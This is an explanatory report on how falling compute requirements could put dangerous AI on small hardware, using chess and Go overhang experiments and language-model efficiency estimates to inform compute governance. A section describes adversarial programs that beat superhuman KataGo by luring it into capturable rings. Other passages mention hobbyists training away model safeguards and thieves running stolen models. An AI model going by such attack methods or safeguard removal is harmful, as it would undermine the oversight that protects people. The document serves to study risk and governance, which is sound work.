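# How little computing power dangerous AI will need as algorithms improve

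## What is being asked, and how computing power is measured

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main ingredients of artificial intelligence. Developers build the most capable AI systems in data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a large city. These data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make the chips, which would help a government that one day wanted to restrain AI. But the compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods and training data. A system that took a whole data centre when it was new takes a fraction of one a few years later.

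The worry that follows from this has three steps:

1. The compute needed for a fixed ability keeps falling.
2. It will fall far enough for AI that could cause a catastrophe to fit on small, common hardware, such as a gaming PC, a phone or the chip in a washing machine.
3. Society will then have no choice but to oversee all computation, on personal and embedded devices as well as in data centres.

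*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that if methods become three times more efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Each step of this argument could be wrong even if the others are right. The trend could slow, or turn out to hold only for very large training runs. It could also continue for decades but level off at more computing power than a phone has, since any task takes some minimum of memory and arithmetic. Even if every laptop could run a dangerous program, the best response would still be uncertain. Defenders with far more hardware might stay ahead, or it might be cheaper to guard the laboratories and materials that an attacker needs. Scher and Thiergart do not claim to know how much compute governments will have to monitor, but they think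 "much more" becomes likelier as time passes. They also warn that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe on privacy.

### Which AI counts as catastrophically dangerous

How soon small machines become a problem depends on what counts as dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can directly cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially aid the development of systems that do, or if someone can modify it to do either.

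This definition is deliberately broad, because a weaker system may help to build a more dangerous successor. It may cover a model that does excellent AI research but could not itself hurt anyone, or a freely downloadable model whose safeguards a hobbyist can train away. However, Barnett puts no number on "substantially". Barnett treats the systems that existed in 2026 as not yet catastrophically dangerous, although AI tools were already helping AI researchers by then, so the threshold must be above that level of help. Careful readers could still disagree by years about when AI reaches it.

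### Operations, memory and bandwidth

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100, a common data-centre chip of 2022, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and would take about 16,000 years to do that many operations. Half a million H100s would take twelve days at full speed, but two or three times as long in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

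Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished parameters to produce output. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires about two FLOP per parameter.

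When a model runs at home, its speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory, rather than by arithmetic. A model with 30 billion parameters fills 15 gigabytes (GB) of memory if each parameter is stored in four bits instead of the usual sixteen, a technique called quantisation. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 15 GB. A top gaming card reads 1,790 GB a second, so it can produce at most about 120 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle more than a thousand. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most six or seven. The model must fit in memory to run at all, and whether it then runs fast enough to use usually depends on bandwidth. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, which reduces how much the chip has to read but not how much memory the model fills.

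### A ladder of hardware, from a gigawatt to a few milliwatts

The largest computing sites are those where companies train frontier models. In November 2026 the largest by power was a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its power at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch estimates its speed at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at about $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. These figures will soon be out of date, because the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projected that another site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. A training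 run may also use only part of a site, since the owner can split it among many jobs and customers.

The next size up is a single server, about as big as a large suitcase, with eight AI chips. NVIDIA (2025) lists its DGX B300 with 2.1 terabytes (TB) of chip memory, a bandwidth of 64 TB a second and a power draw of about 15 kilowatts. The server's speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. NVIDIA advertises 108 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers and 72 × 10^15 for 8-bit ones. According to DigitalOcean, the 8-bit figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. Without that assumption, and for the 16-bit numbers common in training, the server performs about 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

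Its price is less certain. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported about $550,000 in the United States, while Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China* gives nearly $400,000. American export rules ban its sale in China, where sellers ask up to $3.4 million, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The article puts that at five to six times the American price, which implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000.

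Nearly all of a gaming PC's AI speed comes from its graphics card. The strongest common one is NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* lists a power draw of 575 watts and the memory bandwidth used above, 1,790 GB a second. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Specs* lists 105 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the card's general-purpose units; its dedicated AI units are a few times faster. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists a much larger figure, 3,352 trillion "AI" operations a second, but it applies only to numbers stored in very few bits and is not comparable to a 16-bit figure.

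| Rung | Speed (FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training cluster | 7 × 10^20 | tens of millions of GB | millions of TB/s | 1 gigawatt | $35 billion |
| Eight-chip server | 2 × 10^16 | 2,100 GB | 64 TB/s | 15 kilowatts | $400,000–680,000 |
| Gaming PC | 1–4 × 10^14 | 32 GB on the card | 1.8 TB/s | 575 watts (card) | from $5,000 (card) |
| Laptop | about 10^13 | 16–32 GB | about 0.1 TB/s | 30–60 watts | $1,000–2,000 |
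| Phone | a few × 10^12 | 8–12 GB | 0.05–0.08 TB/s | about 5 watts | $500–1,000 |
| Microcontroller | 10^8–10^9 | under 0.001 GB | under 0.001 TB/s | milliwatts to half a watt | a few dollars |

The lower three rows are round figures for ordinary devices, accurate to within a factor of two or three. A microcontroller is the small self-contained computer inside appliances, toys and car parts. A desktop machine with 748 GB of memory now falls between the server and the gaming PC. It went on sale in September 2026 for about $91,100, according to TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop*.

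Hardware prices can rise in the short term, even though the long-run trend that Scher and Thiergart quote is about 1.3 times more FLOP per dollar each year. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025 and later sold for at least $5,000 in America, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. In Germany, the cheapest one cost over €5,200 by September 2026, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Graphics card prices in general rose 35% in the three months before TechSpot published *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). So if dangerous AI does become possible on cheap machines soon, it will have to be mainly because of better methods, rather than cheaper hardware.

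### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a method yields per FLOP. To account for both efficiency and computing power, researchers use effective compute, which Epoch AI defines in its newsletter Gradient Updates as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute.

Suppose a laboratory trained a model in 2024 with 10^25 FLOP, and by 2026 better methods reach the same ability with a quarter of that. The efficiency gain since 2024 is then 4. If the laboratory now uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 3 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new model should be about as able as one trained with that many real operations using 2024 methods. Someone who wants only the 2024 ability needs just 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Leading developers use the efficiency gain to build more able models, while people with small machines use it to reach existing abilities with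 less compute.

Two things complicate the multiplication. Much of what is called algorithmic progress is probably better training data, as the same newsletter points out, and the term here covers both. A bigger problem is that the gain may depend on scale. Epoch describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These runs are tiny, and the pattern may not continue up to the largest ones. But if it does, some of the progress that researchers measure in giant data centres won't help a person who trains on a gaming PC.

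### First versions and mature algorithms

The first working version of a system tends to use more hardware than the task needs, because its builders are trying to find out whether it works at all and use whatever machines get them there. An algorithm is mature when years of refinement have removed most of that waste. The first dangerous system will probably need a gigawatt campus, but the long-run question is how little hardware such a system will need once its algorithms are mature.

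DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, shows how quickly developers can cut wasted compute. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first. A model that takes little compute to train can depend on one that took far more, which matters a good deal if governments can stop the larger model from being trained.

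Nobody can tell in advance how far algorithms will improve. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for cases where existing machines could already do a task and only the better algorithm is missing. The size of the overhang usually becomes clear only after someone finds that algorithm.

### Training it, running it, and running enough of it

"How much hardware does dangerous AI need?" is really three questions, and the answers lie far apart.

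Training needs the most computing power. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips on graphics cards and in AI servers) to train but only a few to run. A gaming PC that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s day and night would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. At that rate, Grok 4's training run would take about 160,000 years, so a hobbyist who wanted to repeat it in one year would need methods 160,000 times more efficient. Barnett quotes estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. If that pace lasted and carried over to small machines, such methods would be three to eleven years away. Memory is a separate obstacle. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card has room for a model of about 2 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight models (those anyone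 can download, run and modify).

Few attackers would train a model from scratch, though. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, or improve one of its skills, only has to adjust it, which takes a small share of the compute used to train it. This is why Scher and Thiergart treat initial training, later adjustment and running the model as separate targets for monitoring, each with its own hardware requirements.

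Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it. According to Barnett, the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about 1 TB. That fits easily in the memory of an eight-chip server, but it slightly exceeds the memory of the $91,100 desktop and is about thirty times what the gaming card can hold. Smaller models already run on laptops. The gap between training and running could shrink, however, because current "reasoning" models do better the longer they run. A model that became dangerous only after an enormous amount of running would still require a large cluster.

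The computing power needed also depends on how many copies of the model must run at once. One may be enough for a person who wants a single piece of advice. Breaking into thousands of networks in one night takes many copies. Doing the work of a whole research laboratory takes either many copies or a long time, because one copy needs almost three years to work as many hours as a thousand copies work in a day. By speed alone, the New Carlisle site equals nearly 40,000 eight-chip servers. A company that trains a model there can use the whole site to run copies on the day training ends, while a thief who steals the model and owns one server can run only as many copies as that server can handle.

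## Board games: from Deep Blue and AlphaGo to home computers

Board games provide the longest record of how much hardware a fixed level of ability needs. The rules of chess and Go stay the same, and programs from different decades can play each other. Chess is most useful as evidence of how much computing power it takes to run a program, and Go as evidence of how much it takes to train one.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,850.

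### Kasparov's level on a 1990s home computer

In May 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, a year after losing to him 4–2. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, lists 32 processors, 11.38 × 10^9 FLOP/s and 200 million chess positions examined per second. A present-day phone performs a few hundred times as many FLOP/s, but that comparison overstates the phone's advantage because Deep Blue also had 480 chips built only to play chess.

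A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, then the replies to them, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three for each side) means examining 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case it reduces the number to about 35^3, or 43,000. Deep Blue also pruned this way, but later programs skip far more lines and judge the positions they reach more accurately.

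*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how much hardware those improvements save. Hippke ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with no neural network, and slowed copies of itself, along with older programs of known strength. Hippke slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could search, then used old benchmarks to find which processors could search that many in tournament time.

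Stockfish played at Kasparov's level when limited to 68 MIPS (million instructions per second). A 100 MHz 486 processor, sold for home computers from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. A desktop PC could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. This is an example of the hardware overhang introduced earlier. Hippke measured it at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or a little over ten years, compared with the best programs of the time.

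Ordinary chess programs of the 1990s were much weaker than Kasparov. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects data on technological progress, the best rated program passed the best human only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2,902. AI Impacts also notes that Deep Blue's win in one short match does not prove it was the stronger player overall.

Hippke repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using online benchmarks of how many positions Stockfish searches per second on old processors instead of inferring these speeds from MIPS ratings. Stockfish 8 now reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997 rather than 1994, and its lead over the PC programs of the time was about ten years. The exact date is uncertain. Hippke's results give Stockfish 2,977 points on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, which searches 6,200 positions a second,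 or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move on which the ratings are based. Hippke says the speeds matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

The slowed copies had more memory than most 486 computers, which could have been a more serious flaw. But Hippke later reported that the size of Stockfish's main memory table changes its strength by only a few points.

Stockfish's development also depended on modern hardware. Its developers test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which nobody could have done on a 486. So the experiment shows that a 1990s PC could have run the program, but not that programmers with 1990s PCs could have produced it.

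### Where the savings run out

The 2021 experiment also shows what happens as the hardware keeps shrinking. Hippke halved the number of positions per move again and again. Some of the results were:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3,288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
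| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

At the top, half the hardware costs almost nothing. At the bottom, each halving turns the program into a clearly weaker player, and at 4,300 positions it plays like a good club member. Kasparov's level lies between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in three minutes, some 300,000 to 500,000 times as many. (The saving in hardware is much smaller than that, because a chip designed for chess spends far less work on each position than a general processor does.)

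The advantage of modern software also shrinks on very old machines. Hippke's 2020 chart shows the gap narrowing towards the era of the 386, the 486's predecessor. The proposed explanation is that a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm. Stockfish 11 had by then gained another 150 points at modern speeds, but Hippke suspected that little of this gain would carry over to a 486. He guessed that the total saving would stay below a factor of 1,000.

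Neural networks, on which today's AI depends, are harder to run on small machines than conventional chess engines. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions. It reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half the computing power for the same rating. Older machines did not have enough memory to run larger networks.

Still, strong chess needs very little computing power. A fast microcontroller performs 10^8 to 10^9 operations a second, which at least matches the 486. The chip in a washing machine is probably fast enough today to play at Kasparov's level. Memory is the tighter limit, because a programmer would have to fit the engine into less than a megabyte.

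### Better programs or faster computers?

The follow-up work began with a question from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) separated better software and bigger computers from a third factor, software better suited to bigger computers. Measuring this third factor takes two experiments. The first runs a new program on old hardware, as Hippke had done. The second runs an old program on new hardware and measures how much of that hardware it needs to match the new program.

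Hippke tried the second experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a current Stockfish and lost every one. Losing every game doesn't show how large the gap in strength is, so Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed about 32 times the computing power to match the newer one. Good home processors had become only eight times faster in those years, which closed 30–50% of the gap in ratings. Hippke credits the other 50–70% to better algorithms. These were games of 30 seconds or less, so the split may differ at tournament speed.

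*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives hardware a larger role. It finds that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and that steady gains in performance took exponential growth in it. But the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate in the historical record, because better programs and faster machines often arrive together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a sudden jump in chess program ratings in 2008, the one notable break in a steady rise from 1984 to 2018. The organisation that kept the ratings had introduced a faster test computer and a stronger program at the same time.

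The split between hardware and software gains also depends on the level of play. From Hippke's graphs, Christiano estimated that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of computing power by a factor of far more than 1,000. At the 2015 level of play, software contributed more than hardware, because the old programs barely approach that level however much computing power they get.

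The experiment with new software on old hardware is the relevant one for small machines because it holds ability fixed, whereas the 32-fold figure partly reflects programs adapting to faster computers. A fifty-fold gain over two decades is only about 1.2 times a year, and a 32-fold gain over eight years is about 1.5 times a year. Both are slower than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart used for AI training.

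### Training a Go champion, from thousands of chips to 27

Go has more legal moves per turn than chess, and rules for telling who is ahead are hard to write. Programs became superhuman only when neural networks learned to judge positions. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

DeepMind (2017) lists the hardware each version of AlphaGo played on. The version that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs with a power rating of over 40,000 watts. The one that beat Lee used 48 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rated at about 10,000 watts. AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger than both, used four TPUs. DeepMind attributes the drop in power use first to better hardware and then to better algorithms.

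Training took far more computing power. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves. A network takes in a position and produces a "policy", which gives a probability for each move, and a "value", which estimates who will win. A search then uses both to explore likely continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, which makes the next search stronger. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for several days, about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's copy of the method, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 V100 GPUs (NVIDIA's data-centre chip of 2017) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years.

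*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a training run in which the program KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs. The run used 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total, and came within about two years of AlphaZero. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

Several changes produced the saving, and most of them draw more learning out of each game:

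- **Quick and slow moves.** A finished game says only who won, so learning to judge positions takes many games. Learning to choose moves takes deep searches, which make each game expensive. KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of its turns, with 600 and later 1,000 steps, and played the rest after a search of 100 to 200 steps. It trained only on the deeply searched turns. Without this, training took 1.37 times as long.
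- **Predicting the details of the result.** KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, the training signal pointed to that corner. Removing these predictions made training 1.65 times as long.
- **A view of the whole board.** The usual network design for Go looks at small neighbourhoods. Wu added layers that summarise the entire board and pass the summary back to every point, which was worth a factor of 1.6.

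Wu removed each improvement separately in shorter runs. The measured factors multiply to 9.1, which leaves more than a fivefold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that some techniques matter more in longer runs, and that ELF's software and infrastructure account for part of the rest. A factor of about 2.6 within the 9.1 comes from features specific to Go, such as territory.

One gaming PC could now repeat KataGo's first training run. The run took 513 V100-days, and a V100 peaks at about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a card with 1–4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would need between five months and two years. Wu mentions that several people had already trained programs from scratch to strong amateur level in days on one GPU. KataGo's developers used their better methods to build a stronger program. By 2022 they had trained its networks for over 15,000 GPU-days, nearly thirty times the total for the first run.

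The computing power needed for chess has since fallen similarly. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network with 6.3 million parameters from random play in two and a half days, on one machine with eight GPUs. Searching 100,000 positions per move, in under five seconds, it reaches 3,251 points on a scale based on Stockfish. Without any search it gets about 1,700, so its strength depends heavily on computing power during play.

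Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of quick and slow moves, but it did not help. Chess games are shorter and their outcomes clearer, so extra finished games were less useful. The quick moves also took 43% of the search work and did not become training examples for choosing moves. This technique did not transfer from Go to chess, so a 50-fold saving in Go may not carry over to an unrelated field.

### What superhuman Go needs now

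KataGo's first full version beat ELF on a single V100, taking 7.5 to 9 seconds per move. Later versions need much less computing power. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 "visits" per move, where a visit is one step of the search and usually requires one run of the network.

The 64-visit threshold gives a rough hardware requirement. One of KataGo's large networks has 40 blocks of 256 channels, or about 47 million parameters, which take up about 0.1 GB at 16 bits each. The network applies almost all of them at each of the board's 361 points, so one visit takes about 2 × 47 million × 361 = 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, and 64 visits take about 2 × 10^12. At full speed, a laptop that performs 10^13 FLOP/s could do this in a quarter of a second, and a phone in about a second. Real programs run well below full speed, and the threshold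 comes from a later network of a different size, so the actual times could be several times longer. Even then, a phone would have plenty of time in a normal game.

On a microcontroller running at 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s, each move would take between half an hour and six hours, and the network would be at least fifty times too large for the chip's memory. With known methods, the minimum hardware for superhuman Go therefore lies somewhere between a microcontroller and a phone. The minimum for chess is probably lower.

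Weaker play needs even less computing power. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, running on one core of an ordinary processor and searching only one step per move, held a rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server. According to the commenter, the older programs could not reach this strong amateur level even on large computing clusters.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

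These hardware figures describe how well KataGo plays against ordinary opponents, but it does far worse against a program trained to exploit its mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such a program with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. They could query KataGo's network as often as they liked but could not see its parameters. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

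The adversarial program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by coaxing it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. Human experts can learn the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search did not fix the problem. At 10 million visits per move, more than 100,000 times the superhuman threshold, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

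Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a new one won 91% of games at 512 visits, with a different trick and 6% of KataGo's training compute. Another still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a version from May 2024.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. A fresh attacker then beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.
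- They replaced the network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board in another way. It fell to the same kind of attack.

In most of these tests, extra search made KataGo lose less often, so reliable play takes more hardware than play that is superhuman on average. How much more is unknown, because no tested amount was enough. A small dangerous AI might likewise be highly capable and still have gaps that defenders could find, if they can get a copy to practise on. But the attackers in these experiments had less compute than KataGo, so a defender whose AI has similar gaps could lose to someone with much less hardware.

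### How far other tasks resemble board games

Board games suit efficient algorithms unusually well. The rules are short and fixed, and a program given those rules can generate as much perfect training data as its computing power allows. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random moves, with only the rules, and reached superhuman play within 24 hours. KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games, each with an exact result. Nobody can simulate a biology laboratory, or the people an attacker needs to deceive, that quickly and accurately. Mathematics and some kinds of hacking are closer to games, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a break-in worked.

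Game programs also need little stored knowledge. The complete tables of chess endings with up to seven pieces fill 140 TB, but Hippke estimates that they add only about 50 points to a program's rating. Books of opening moves add little too. A chess program can work out most of what it needs during the game, but no program can work out by calculation alone which version of some software has a known flaw. The top open-weight language models take up about 1 TB, some ten thousand times as much as the Go network above, and much of what they hold is facts about the world. Some of these facts could be stored on a disk or online instead of in the model, but they still have to be stored somewhere.

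Hippke expected many problems to run into limits of memory and waiting time, and gave the example that no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car. A commenter on Christiano's post also objected to using chess as a guide, because people choose to study it for its long history of steady progress. For some problems a single paper has cut the computing power needed by many orders of magnitude, while others have seen almost no improvement except from hardware. Nobody can tell from the chess record which kind of problem a dangerous ability will be.

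Christiano drew a more worrying lesson in 2018, before Hippke's experiments. He said people once thought of chess as a test of human intelligence, yet "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play it much better than a human. Hippke's results are consistent with this. A honeybee's brain has about a billion connections between its nerve cells. Even if each connection did the work of only one operation a second, the brain would perform more than ten times as many operations per second as the 486.

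Christiano thought that the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows by how much. He found it conceivable that a mind as intelligent as a crow, if designed purely for science and engineering, would outcompete humans at both. Chess makes that idea harder to dismiss, because it shows that intuitions about which tasks need a large brain can be badly wrong. But it is weak evidence that the idea is true. Human brains did not evolve to play chess, so a specialised program could be far more efficient at it. Planning, using tools and understanding other people are much closer to what brains evolved to do, so specialised programs may have less room to improve on them there.

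## Language models: how fast the cost of training a given ability falls

Language models can do far more than game programs, and the compute needed to train one to a given level seems to fall faster than it did for chess. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold. Even small differences in this rate matter over a decade, since a twofold reduction each year compounds to about 1,000-fold and a threefold reduction to about 59,000-fold.

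### Fitting a trend to hundreds of models

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text. Researchers describe this with a scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

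Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to this formula. They assumed that each year's better methods have the same effect as increasing the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D) by a fixed percentage, and fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, close to the threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart used. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason.

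The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. But companies with the largest datasets probably also tend to have the best methods, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from each. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) tentatively estimates that the resulting bias overstates the pace of algorithmic progress about ninefold. If so, the halving time would be around six years instead of eight months.

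Ho and colleagues' main formula also gives small and large training runs the same percentage saving. They tried versions that let the benefit of extra parameters and data change over time, and some predicted the results almost as well. So their data could not show whether the savings depend on scale, which matters a lot for small machines.

### Finding the cheapest model at each level

Another method uses test scores instead of a scaling law. It finds the least training compute that any model had needed to reach a given score by each date, and measures how fast that amount falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He drew a separate line for each of twelve levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median line showed compute falling by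 a factor of 16 per year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted showed a factor of almost 60 per year.

The lines show compute falling by a factor of about 2 a year at one level of ability and 30,000 a year at another, and no line is based on more than eight models. One critic objected that the result depends on a few inefficiently trained models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for their ability, and when such a model is the first to reach a level, any competent successor looks like a large gain in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average dropped to a factor of 44 a year and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the objection.

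Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from running for longer rather than from training. Scher forecast a 20-fold saving for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher's figure measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls. This is the relevant quantity for small machines, but it includes any benefit the later models got from the earlier ones.

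*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It assumed that ability rises by a fixed amount, k, each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the training method stayed the same within each family, and got an average of 0.168. Better methods added 0.297 points of ability a year, so the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The three families taken separately give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

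Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he called the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study.

By Ho's estimate of a tenfold yearly saving, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho himself found this odd, because their designs are not that different.

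### Gains that grew with the size of the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the savings in computing power. They trained small models with and without each of several well-known improvements. Most of these reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements partly overlap.

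They then added estimates from other research for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network. The total gain in efficiency was about 76-fold, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

The explanation Gundlach and colleagues propose is that some improvements save more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To reach an easy target it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a harder one 29 times less. (These figures come from a revised version of the experiment that Epoch described.) Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the total saving since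 the LSTM is about 3,360:

| Source of the saving | Factor at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data, found in 2022 | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

The improvements in the first two rows depend on the size of the training run, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together may have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 20. Chips following Moore's law would have improved by more than that in ten years.

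This means the yearly rate can partly reflect larger models rather than better algorithms. If nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but companies had kept training larger ones, each year's models would have beaten LSTMs by a wider margin. A fitted trend would then have shown steady algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

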